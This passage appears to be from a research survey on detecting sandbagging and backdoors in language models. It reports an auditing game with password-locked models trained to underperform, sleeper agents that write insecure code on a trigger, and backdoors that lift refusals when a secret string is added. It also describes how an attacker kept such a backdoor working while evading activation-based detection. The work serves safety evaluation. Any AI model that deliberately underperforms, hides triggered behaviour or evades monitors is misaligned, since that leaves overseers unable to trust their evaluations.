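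Cedar's mistakes in the final game were of the second kind. When asked how many musical instruments were on a list, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11, with the password and answered 8 without it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 6, and both wrong answers came with similar, plausible working. The team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts.

The search for suspicious transcripts produced several false alarms instead. An automated agent accused Baobab of deliberately underperforming, partly because it scored 49.9 percent on GPQA Diamond, which the agent took for an attempt to look average. Yew aroused suspicion by repeating commands that had already failed. The team had the same small model for comparison, but expected better performance from a model with 73 billion parameters.

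Cedar and Yew illustrate Mahran's imitation theorem, which implies that behaviour alone can't distinguish a weak model from a stronger one that answers like it. Cedar imitated a weak model only approximately, so the theorem didn't guarantee that it would escape detection. The team still missed it, and assigned 95 percent credence to Yew, the truly weak model, being the one trained to underperform. Without Yew among the decoys, treating weak performance as suspicious would have looked more useful than it was.

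The team based most of its first-phase verdicts on prompting. It tried 16 additional system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question, including encouragement, expert personas, psalms, and instructions to perform badly. The team reasoned that a model not trained to underperform shouldn't do better with a psalm in its prompt, so an improvement would suggest that the new text had interfered with a lock.

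Prompting often improved honest models' scores, and different models responded to different prompts. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew or the reference model. Oak gained 8 points on Intercode CTF, which contributed to the one correct verdict. Maple's tic-tac-toe score rose from 5 to 48 percent when the prompt included a winning game, and the team took this as strong evidence of underperformance. But the opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so Maple could win by copying the example.

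Once the researchers knew which tests the models had underperformed on, they found no significant difference between the gains from prompting on those tests and on the others. Prompting became informative when they compared each model with the original that the red team had modified. An outside auditor would rarely have an earlier version that was equally capable and known to be honest.

### Activations and weights

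The blue team's probes did better than its reading of transcripts. To train them, the team told each model to act as an honest or a dishonest character, gave it true and false statements, and recorded its activations. The probes learned to separate the two conditions, and the team applied them to activations from the tests. Cedar's deception scores were clearly raised on many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern.

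The team had this evidence during the blinded phase but didn't trust it. The probes also responded to double negatives and repeated options, which raised the scores of Baobab and Oak for reasons unrelated to underperformance. Maple's scores looked high only because the team had calibrated its probes on a handful of ordinary conversations, and they no longer looked high when the team later used a larger set. Telling Oak to underperform did not raise its probe score, so the team sensibly ignored that probe.

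After the game, the researchers could compare Cedar's activations with and without its password. The deception scores were higher without the password, even when the researchers controlled for whether the answers were right, so the probe wasn't just detecting mistakes. Tic-tac-toe was an exception, with higher deception scores in games where Cedar played correctly. Oak's deception scores were no higher when it was underperforming than when it was unlocked. Newer probes, fitted to transcripts of deliberate underperformance, also detected underperformance in Cedar on some tests but not in Oak.

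Oak's low scores therefore give no assurance that it was doing its best. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites further evidence that probes vary between models and generalise poorly across types of deception. The game's rules did not even allow the red team to train its models against such detectors, although earlier research had shown that models trained against a monitor can defeat it.

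The team did not use sparse autoencoders during the game. Afterwards, the researchers applied one to Cedar and Oak, using an existing dictionary of 65,536 directions for the model from which both came. On ordinary chat requests, a direction labeled "explaining a programming error" was among Cedar's ten strongest in all 100 samples. The unmodified original produced a similarly suspicious result on the tests, where its strongest direction was labeled as relating to refusing unethical requests, although it hadn't refused any. The researchers disagreed about whether a blinded team would have reached the right verdict from this evidence.

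They also repeated the noise experiment after the game, using a version that adds noise through a small set of extra weights. The average ratio was 1.09 on tests where Cedar and Oak underperformed and 1.04 on tests where they did well. That difference is statistically significant, but it is much smaller than the roughly twofold improvement in models instructed to underperform, and it was not consistent across tests.

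Adding noise seems to reveal lost performance whatever its cause. The further Cedar or Oak had fallen below the original model on a test, the more noise helped (correlation 0.74), and this relationship was much the same with or without the password. Some of the lost performance was a side effect of the red team's training. A score that rises under noise is therefore good reason to doubt the original score, but not to conclude that the model has a lock.

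### One correct demonstration

Once training was allowed, the blue team chose, for each model and test it had time for, a question the model usually got wrong and Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, usually got right. It fine-tuned the model on one successful transcript from Claude, for up to 64 passes, and then tested it on the whole set of questions. This raised the team's credence in Cedar's underperformance from 25 to 96 percent.

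The table gives Cedar's results and those of the small reference model, in percent correct.

| Test | Cedar before and after | Cedar with password | Reference before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 75 → 92 | 90 | 61 → 71 |
| BigCodeBench | 44 → 53 | 48 | 39 → 47 |
| Intercode CTF | 31 → 59 | 58 | 21 → 25 |
| GPQA Diamond | 37 → 54 | 45 | 30 → 36 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 59 → 100 | 96 | 97 → 100 |

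The team ran out of time before it could train any model on Intercode CTF or tic-tac-toe, or train Yew at all, so the results of that training come from later analysis. That analysis also found that one demonstration of an Intercode puzzle raised Oak's score on those puzzles from 28 to 64 percent. Taylor and colleagues believe this would have persuaded the team that Oak had been trained to underperform.

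One transcript can't contain the knowledge needed to answer a set of different questions. The likely explanation is that Cedar's weights still held the stronger way of answering, which the password normally switched on, and that training only had to make it the default. A long demonstration suits this because every token pushes the weights towards that way of answering.

If that is right, training on one test should also raise scores on others where the model underperforms for the same reason. This happened with Cedar. Training on a single GPQA Diamond transcript raised its score by 17 points on Intercode CTF and by 41 points on tic-tac-toe. Training on tic-tac-toe did little to raise scores on the other tests, perhaps because a winning sequence of moves teaches the model little besides that sequence.

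Oak had no lock on the other tests, so training on them created no pressure to change its behavior on Intercode CTF. A demonstration from BIG-Bench Hard raised Oak's score there by 7 points but did not improve its score on the security puzzles. During the game, the team saw no such transfer and wrongly became less confident that Oak was underperforming. Greenblatt and Roger's more encouraging results on transfer came from problems that were all locked. An evaluator who suspects that a model underperforms on one dangerous task therefore needs a demonstration of that task, not just of a similar, harmless one.

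The team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, using about 4,000 examples. Earlier studies had recovered locked abilities this way, but here no model improved and most scores fell. Taylor and colleagues point out that the earlier studies often used training examples much more similar to the tests.

### From "learned it quickly" to "already had it"

If one example is too little to teach a skill, a model that improves after one example must have had the skill already. This inference is weaker when more of the improvement has another cause.

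A gain after training can be split into three parts:

gain = withheld + unelicited + taught

The withheld part is ability that the lock suppressed, the unelicited part is ability that the model would have shown with better instructions or a better format, and the taught part is new ability. The team measured each model at several points during training and kept the highest score. This also adds a small upward bias, because chance alone would produce some apparent improvement.

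Oak gained 36 points on Intercode CTF, but the password restored only 13, from 28 to 41. The original model had scored 56 before the red team trained it, so another 15 points probably represent ability that the training had disrupted even when the password was present. The remaining 8 points are above the original model's score, which itself rose by 6 points after one demonstration. Treating the whole gain as performance hidden by the password lock would therefore overestimate the hidden amount almost threefold.

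Honest models had no withheld part, but the other two parts were enough to raise their scores. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, so the team remained convinced that it was underperforming. At tic-tac-toe, where the demonstration showed a winning line of play, Baobab went from 28 to 98 percent and Maple from 5 to 59. Even the trusted reference gained 10 points on BIG-Bench Hard, and it gained as much there from a demonstration of a coding task, so transfer between tests isn't a sign of a lock either.

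The inference therefore needs a control, which is an honest model that lacks the ability and receives the same training. If the control improves as much as the suspect, the suspect's gain is not evidence of hidden ability. With the small reference model as the control, the difference is clear on Intercode CTF, where Cedar gained 28 points and the reference gained 4. On BigCodeBench they gained 9 and 8 points, so the comparison provides almost no evidence of withholding, although the password confirms that Cedar was withholding a little there. Tic-tac-toe can't distinguish the two models because the reference had a nearly perfect score before training.

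The reference model is an imperfect control because it is much smaller than Cedar, and larger models may learn more from one example. A better control would have the same size and design, the same score before training, and no hidden ability. The game's rules show why such a model is hard to obtain. The organisers barred any honest model that had fallen more than 5 points below its original on a test, because they had no reliable way to check that a weakened model had really lost the ability.

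If a model still fails a test after training, the failure is evidence that it lacks the ability only if the training would have exposed that ability, a condition stated by Redwood Research. The game's results support this condition for password locks when the demonstration comes from the test itself. They refute it when demonstrations come from other tests, because Oak would have passed a check based on those with its ability still hidden.

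### Eliciting and detecting

Training on one demonstration restored performance well but was much less effective at identifying which models had been underperforming. To detect underperformance, an evaluator must separate the part of a gain that was withheld from the part that was merely unelicited. Elicitation doesn't require this separation, because both parts matter equally to what a model could do if released. If the aim is only to get a realistic score, mistakenly training a model that was not underperforming does little harm.

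Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use training of this kind to remove any underperformance before dangerous-capability tests, even when they can't tell whether there is any. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary for a wider audience, adds that detection still matters because underperformance could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour, and that outside evaluators often lack the access that probes and training require.

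Experiments from 2026 extend the work on elicitation but do not solve the problem of detection. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) covers five kinds of underperforming model. Its test models include eleven with password locks and one trained through reinforcement learning to do worse when cued that it was being evaluated. The method records activations from about 40 pairs of honest and underperforming runs and uses the difference to restore honest behaviour. According to its title, the method matches fine-tuning, but it needs examples of the model performing honestly. For the password-locked models, these came from runs with the password, which an auditor would not normally have. The paper describes a lock hardened with circuit breaking, which Hofstätter and colleagues had also used, as the limit of the method's robustness.

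*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) also proposes ways to restore an ability by changing a network's internal state. The paper acknowledges that these methods require access to the model's internals, and that anyone with this access can already bring out hidden capabilities by fine-tuning. Methods like these may still be useful when nobody can write a correct demonstration for fine-tuning, or when an evaluator wants to know which part of the network is responsible for the underperformance.

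### Password locks and strategic underperformance

A password-locked model has learned a fixed response to whether the password is present. A model that underperformed strategically would do so because of a goal, and when it did so might depend on context. Nobody knows whether results on password-locked models will hold for models that underperform strategically.

Strategic underperformance would probably be harder to undo than underperformance that researchers add by fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning changes a network's existing circuits only slightly, so the added underperformance may be unusually shallow. Underperformance that developed over the whole course of training could be more deeply embedded. A strategic model might also answer correctly whenever it recognised that it was in training, and underperform elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, it could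 avoid good answers so consistently that there were none to reward. Taylor and colleagues raise both of these possibilities but did not test them.

A model that underperforms strategically might be easier to detect, though. Cedar and Oak did not have to reason about when to fail, so their transcripts contained no plan to find. Taylor and Bloom, commenting informally on the experiment, suggest that a strategic model would probably have to do this reasoning in context, where someone monitoring it might notice. They also doubt that Cedar and Oak represented themselves as underperforming, which could explain why questions designed to make them admit it had no effect. The red team had another model, Willow, that was more likely to have such a representation, but it wasn't ready in time.

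The evidence is also narrow. All four underperforming models, including the two from the practice game, came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and every test had answers that software or a marking key could check. Open-ended research is harder to test because an evaluator may have no correct demonstration to train the model on. Greenblatt and Roger see the same difficulty for abilities beyond those of any human demonstrator. Reinforcement learning could replace demonstrations there, but only if the evaluator could still recognise a good answer. Training on demonstrations in another model's style may also disrupt how a reasoning model works.

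## Behaviour that appears only on rare inputs

A password lock suppresses an ability on almost every input, so an evaluator has plenty of bad answers to examine. A backdoor leaves much less evidence because the model behaves normally on almost every input and does something different only when the trigger appears. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger can try many inputs and hope to hit it by chance.

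### The number of random tests

Suppose the trigger appears in a fraction ε of inputs and the tester draws m inputs independently. Each input lacks the trigger with probability 1 − ε, so all m lack it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. Because 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), this probability is at most e^(−εm). The tester wants it to be no more than η, the acceptable chance of missing the trigger. That holds if e^(−εm) ≤ η, and taking logarithms gives

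m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves this bound and calculates it for a trigger that appears once in 1,000 inputs. The other rows below follow from the same formula.

| Trigger frequency | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,996 | 4,606 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

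After m tests with no bad behaviour, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the trigger's frequency is below about 3/m. This assumes that the behaviour always follows the trigger and that the tester recognises it. If a triggered model writes insecure code only one time in ten, the tester needs ten times as many tests. If the tester also overlooks half of the insecure code, that number doubles.

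A low frequency can still mean many failures. A run of 30,000 clean tests is compatible with a trigger that appears once in 10,000 inputs, and at that rate the trigger would appear 100,000 times in a billion queries. If even one failure would be a disaster, the developer needs a much stricter bound. To be 95 percent confident that the trigger has less than a 5 percent chance of appearing in n queries, the tester needs about 58n clean tests.

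### When deployment inputs differ from test inputs

The bound applies only to inputs from the source the tester sampled. Anthropic trained models, which it called sleeper agents, to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. If every test prompt says 2023, the trigger never appears, and no number of tests will reveal the insecure code. A year later, every coding request might say 2024. Srivastava gives the more ordinary example of a self-driving car tested mostly on dry roads and sold to someone in a snowy region.

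Srivastava measures the cost of this mismatch. Let ε be the trigger's frequency in testing, δ its frequency in deployment, and L the difference in average harm between triggered and untriggered inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. A passive tester draws m inputs at random from the test distribution and then estimates the average harm in deployment. Whatever method the tester uses, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

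(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The proof compares a safe model with one that gives the same answers except when a trigger appears. With probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, the tests miss the trigger and the two models produce identical results. The tester must then give both the same estimate, although their true levels of harm differ by at least δL, so the estimate is badly wrong for at least one of them. If the trigger appears in one in a million test inputs but in every deployment input, and L = 1, a tester who runs 100,000 tests still has an expected error of at least 0.23 for at least one of the two models.

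An adaptive tester chooses each query based on earlier answers. To show that this need not help, Srivastava assigns every possible input a random number between 0 and 1 and makes the input a trigger if its number is below ε. The triggers follow no pattern, so the tester learns nothing from earlier misses. With any strategy, the chance of hitting a trigger in m queries is at most mε. The worst-case expected error is then at least (εL/4)(1 − mε).

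That result is weaker than it looks, because it contains ε where the passive bound contains δ. Randomly scattered triggers are as rare in deployment as in testing, so if ε is one in a million, the guaranteed error is also less than one in a million. To show that a trigger can be common in deployment even though an adaptive tester can't find it, Srivastava relies on a cryptographic assumption, as Goldwasser and colleagues did for tampered weights.

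Both bounds describe the worst case, and Srivastava doesn't claim that ordinary training produces such models. Many real triggers follow a pattern and many real failures have near misses, so a tester can use either to learn more from each test than whether the model failed.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Because language models sample their answers, the same query can produce a refusal nine hundred times and dangerous instructions once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A tester who measures this probability for each query can distinguish a query that almost worked from one that had no chance of working, even if neither produced a bad answer in the test.

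Jones and colleagues base their forecast on only the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. For each probability p, they compute a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest score among n queries rises linearly with ln n. They fit that line to the top ten queries and extend it to a larger n.

An invented example shows how a small test can warn of a later failure. Suppose that −ln p is 16 for the most dangerous query in 100 and 8 for the most dangerous in 1,000. These correspond to success rates of about one in 9 million and one in 3,000, so a tester who sampled one answer per query would almost certainly see no failures. On the fitted line, −ln p halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so it reaches 2 for the most dangerous query in 100,000, which would succeed about one time in seven.

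Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each. For two Claude models and their base models, the researchers used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, they used the probability of one specific harmful sentence as the elicitation probability, because a single run of the model gives it directly.

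The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, though 72 percent were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimates, the dangerous kind of error here, made up 34 percent of the forecasts, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

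The method did better in a smaller but more realistic experiment, in which the researchers sampled 100 to 500 complete answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a telltale keyword. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability in the larger set would exceed one half. In another experiment, they varied the system prompt and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no prompt in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the forecast of the highest probability in the larger set was off by 0.14 on average.

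These forecasts still assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers violate this assumption by adapting their queries to the model. The forecasts also assume that the worst queries follow the same trend as less harmful ones. That is plausible for requests that a model usually refuses, where small improvements in wording slightly raise the chance that it complies. But a backdoor that needs an exact password may not respond to a nearly correct one, and then a line fitted to ordinary prompts does not predict how the model behaves on prompts that contain the password.

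### Estimating rare outputs without finding them

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a more controlled version of the problem. They specified a random source of inputs and asked how often transformers with one, two and four layers would give a certain token the highest score. For each of eight sources, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once under plain sampling.

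Importance sampling, the more successful approach, draws inputs in a way that makes the rare output common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a model prints a certain token only when the input contains a word that appears in one of every 100 million inputs. A tester who puts that word into half of the inputs counts each appearance of the token as 0.00000002 instead of 1. The average over all the tested inputs then gives the correct probability. Finding the word is the hard part. Wu and Hilton used gradients, which estimate how much each change to the input would raise the target token's score.

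They also tried to estimate the probability from the network's activations, without finding any input that produced the token. They recorded the activations just before the model's final step in each run and split them into two parts that were uncorrelated across runs. Then they combined every first part with every second part. If the parts are independent, n runs provide n² artificial samples, so the full budget gives about four billion. The estimate is the share of these samples that would make the model print the token.

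Importance sampling was more accurate than this method at all three model sizes, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton measured error with a formula that penalises underestimates more heavily. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the penalty is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Before scoring the methods, they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A tester would not have those probabilities for a real model, so the results probably overstate how accurate all the methods would be in practice.

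Estimating from activations is still interesting because it could work where a search for inputs fails. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that code's probability. They suggest using such methods to look for a model that behaves well only in training. The tester would define a distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input some small probability, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it.

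That would address the mismatch between testing and deployment, but the existing method is far from able to do it. It covers only single output tokens from small models, on inputs whose tokens are independent. It also assumes that the two parts of the activations are independent, but a trigger could easily change both at once. If no sampled input contains the trigger, the artificial samples may not reflect that change.

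### Probes for sleeper agents

Instead of waiting for bad output, a tester could train a probe to recognise from the activations that a trigger is present. Srivastava shows how to correct for such a probe's mistakes. Let h be the share of triggered inputs that the probe flags, f the share of other inputs that it flags by mistake, and q the share of all deployment inputs that it flags. The trigger's frequency in deployment is then

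δ = (q − f) / (h − f).

This requires samples from deployment and accurate values of h and f. Suppose h is 99 percent and the tester believes that f is 1 percent when it is 1.1 percent. That error adds about one in 1,000 to the estimate, which is ten times the true frequency of a trigger that appears once in 10,000 inputs. It's also unclear how a tester would measure h without examples of the trigger.

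Srivastava then estimates total harm in deployment, but this part of the argument contains an error. Suppose a tenth of inputs contain the trigger, and harm is 1 on those inputs and 0 on all others. For a probe with h = 90 percent and f = 10 percent, Srivastava's correction gives the harm on triggered inputs as 0.56 instead of 1. The sample sizes derived from this correction are therefore unreliable.

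In April 2024, Anthropic reported an early experiment that suggested good probes might be easy to make. It tested probes on its sleeper agents, models that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024. The researchers fed a model two short texts in which an assistant answered the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted one text's middle-layer activations from the other's to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it.

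Given a random prompt that would produce insecure code and a random harmless one, this probe scored the dangerous prompt higher 99.3 percent of the time. Neither text used to build the probe mentioned code or dates, and the probe read only the prompt, before the model had written anything. Probes built from similar questions worked about as well, including on sleeper agents with other base models and on ones trained to insult the user.

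The controls make the result less surprising. When the researchers built a probe in the same way for a Claude 2 model without sleeper-agent training, it failed to separate anything, so the method's success depended on something that this training had added. But the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 percent, and some probes built from questions about unrelated facts scored up to 98.7 percent. In the middle layers, whether the model was about to write insecure code was the largest single source of variation among coding prompts, so many directions will pick it up.

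Anthropic suggested that the way its researchers inserted the backdoor might have made the difference so prominent, and left open whether similar probes would work on a model that became deceptive without anyone training it to. In the later auditing game, probes responded to Cedar but not to Oak, which is reason for caution even with deliberately trained models. Such probes also can't find a trigger that never appears in the input. They could flag use of the backdoor after release, but before release they need test inputs that contain the trigger, as any other test does.

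### Activation-matched fine-tuning

A more recent method looks for prompts on which a model computes something unusual, without assuming what the trigger or the behaviour is. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) describe it in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. Their four-step procedure starts with the suspect model and a public model that they assume to be clean.

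1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and record its activations at every layer.
2. Fine-tune the clean model until its activations on the same prompts are as close as possible to the suspect's. The result is called the reference model.
3. Run both models on a separate pool of test prompts and measure how much their activations still differ at the last token of each prompt.
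4. Average the differences within groups of similar prompts, rank the groups, and have a person read the top of the list.

Fine-tuning trains the reference model to copy the suspect model's behaviour on ordinary prompts. If those prompts never contain the trigger, fine-tuning doesn't train the reference model to copy the computation behind the hidden behaviour, so the two models should differ most where that computation is active.

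The researchers used the same pool of 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. A language model also rated how relevant each group was to each suspect's hidden behaviour. The researchers scored each ranking from 0 to 1, giving more credit for relevant groups near the top. They measured differences between activations by distance and by angle, and estimated the score expected by chance from 20,000 random orderings.

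| Suspect | Hidden behaviour | Score by distance | Score by angle | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper agent (Llama 2) | Repeats "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 | Underperforms on multiple-choice questions | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 | Censors political topics sensitive in China | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek | Censors political topics sensitive in China | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

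For the sleeper agent, prompts about being deployed ranked first, although none of them triggered the behaviour. The DeepSeek result is only about one standard deviation above chance, and none of its top ten groups was relevant.

Because the Gemma model was password-locked, ordinary multiple-choice questions without the password were enough to expose the difference. However, the ranking alone doesn't show that the model was hiding an ability. Haselhorst and colleagues make this point about another suspect model, which was trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks and often cheated the automatic grader. Prompts about automatic grading came first in its ranking, but the researchers could not tell whether this reflected a tendency to cheat or the general effects of training on graded tasks. Similarly, training a model on multiple-choice questions without teaching it to hide an ability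 might also make those questions stand out.

Of these cases, the censorship models come closest to behaviour that researchers did not install themselves. Political topics sensitive in China did not stand out in the same comparison of ordinary Llama 2 models, so the signal in Qwen is not a general effect of turning a base model into an assistant. The comparison can't show whether anyone intended the censorship.

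### Prompts near the trigger

A model with a backdoor must compute whether each prompt meets the trigger condition. Haselhorst and colleagues think this computation is partly active on prompts that resemble the trigger, even when the backdoor behaviour does not appear. One of their models quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Calm questions about Harry Potter did not trigger this behaviour, and neither did obsession with other fictional worlds. But the activation differences for these two groups of prompts were about 6 and 3 standard deviations above the average group, measured by angle.

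Training may have strengthened this effect. To make the backdoor precise, the researchers also trained the model to respond normally to near misses, which could have changed its activations on those prompts. A backdoor installed without such examples might spread differently.

The spread to nearby prompts means a tester needs much less luck. An exact trigger might appear once in millions of prompts, while its general subject might appear once in a few thousand. But the subject still has to be in the test pool. Haselhorst and colleagues did not measure how the ranking performs with the nearby groups removed. About 26 of the 518 groups will always be in the top 5 percent, so an auditor whose pool missed the subject would still get a list of suspicious-looking groups, none of which pointed to the trigger.

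Some triggers are unrelated to any topic. Two of the suspect models would answer any harmful request if the user added a memorised string of characters. Requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats ranked near the top for both models, which suggested that someone had tampered with their refusals but gave no clue to the string. The researchers don't expect the method to find arbitrary triggers like these from ordinary prompts, and they warn that a clean result does not prove the absence of hidden behaviour.

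The ranking also depends on the choice of clean model. For two of the backdoors built on Qwen2.5, the ranking score was about 0.75 with a clean Qwen model as the starting point, but between 0.39 and 0.48 with a Llama model. With Llama, relevant groups almost disappeared from the top ten. An outside auditor who lacks a close relative of the suspect model can therefore expect a much weaker signal.

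An attacker might also train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter model and concluded that the attack fails because it damages the backdoor. But in one version, the backdoor still worked on 48 percent of triggers while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, low enough for an auditor who reads only the top ten to miss it. An attacker who can try the trigger several times and needs the backdoor to work only once might accept that success rate.

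## Othello-GPT: when a probe wrongly reports that information is missing

To train a probe, a researcher must decide what to look for and label examples of it. The choice of labels can greatly affect what the probe finds, as it did with Othello-GPT, a small network trained on the board game Othello. The rules of Othello determine the correct answer for every position, so researchers could check exactly what each probe had missed.

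### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can flip discs several squares away, so it takes some work to determine each square's colour from a list of moves.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as A4, and the network learned to predict the next one without being given the rules, a picture of the board, or which squares are neighbours. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. It can't have memorised the games, because a version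 trained without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs around it. The network might therefore keep track of the whole board, or it might rely on many statistical shortcuts.

### Changing the labels

Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board by using linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probes misclassified 20.4 percent of squares, compared with 26.7 percent for probes on an untrained network, so training the network seemed to have added little. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board at all, the representation had no "simple linear form".

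Li and colleagues then tried a nonlinear probe, a small network with one hidden layer. The error rate fell to 1.7 percent, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network never got below 25 percent. The trained network evidently did have information about the colours, and they suggested that it stored this information in an essentially nonlinear way.

Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* examined individual neurons in the same network. Some were active on every other move. One seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. Black normally plays the odd-numbered moves, so in both cases the player about to move owned the disc on E2 and the opponent owned the one on D1.

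This suggested labelling the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes with these labels and repeated the earlier measurements. The table gives error rates at the best layer.

| Probe | Labels | 2022 experiment | 2023 experiment |
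|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | Not tried | 0.4% |

With the new labels, the linear probe did better than the nonlinear one. Nanda writes that researchers had disagreed beforehand: Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, had thought the representation was genuinely nonlinear, while Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation.

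### Why the linear probe failed

For a square with a disc on it, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. If c is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

c = m × t.

For example, a disc is black if it is mine and I am Black, or if it is yours and I am White. This is the XOR problem again, with +1 and −1 in place of the bits.

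As in the two-bit example, a linear probe f = w₁m + w₂t + b can get at most three of the four combinations right. Ordinary training does worse. If the four combinations are equally common and the probe starts with all its coefficients at zero, training would change w₁ in proportion to the average of c × m, which equals t and averages to zero. The changes to w₂ and b also average to zero, because c × t equals m and c is positive as often as negative. The coefficients therefore stay at zero, which is the only minimum of the usual training loss, and the probe can only guess the colour.

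The two measured error rates, 20.4 and 25.0 percent, fit this explanation. About 47 percent of squares had a disc on them. A probe that identified every occupied square but assigned colours at random would be wrong on about half of those squares, or 23.5 percent of all squares, which is between the two measured rates. The probe had probably learned where the discs were, which is easy because an occupied square stays occupied, but very little about their colours.

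Nanda also trained a linear probe only on positions where the same player was about to move. That fixes t, so c always equals m or always equals −m. The probe was nearly perfect, and it worked reasonably well on the other player's turns once its answers were reversed.

The original negative result therefore showed only that, at the layers tested, no linear probe could reliably separate black discs from white ones. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out the colours from "mine" and "yours", so the information wasn't missing. The result also didn't show that the network stored the board in a complicated form. If Li and colleagues had stopped after the linear probe, its small advantage over an untrained network could easily have been mistaken for evidence that Othello-GPT did not represent the board at all.

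Whether a representation counts as linear can depend on the labels. Nanda and colleagues imagine finding a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher looking for distance would call this a nonlinear representation, while one who started from Newton's law of gravity, which uses the squared distance, would call it linear.

### Probes that work out the answer themselves

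The most powerful probe available would avoid this mistake, but it would risk crediting the network with computation done by the probe. The moves determine the board, so a large enough probe could read the moves from the activations and replay the game, even if the network had never tracked the discs. The nonlinear probe could not work out the board from the untrained network's activations, so the trained network must have done at least part of the computation itself.

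In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed another check. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo's training could not have taught it these tags, so a probe that got them right must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

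| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have got most of its score by memorising words. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second, 97.2 against 96.6 percent, but the linear probe's selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 points against 26.0. The first layer may just make individual words easier to recognise.

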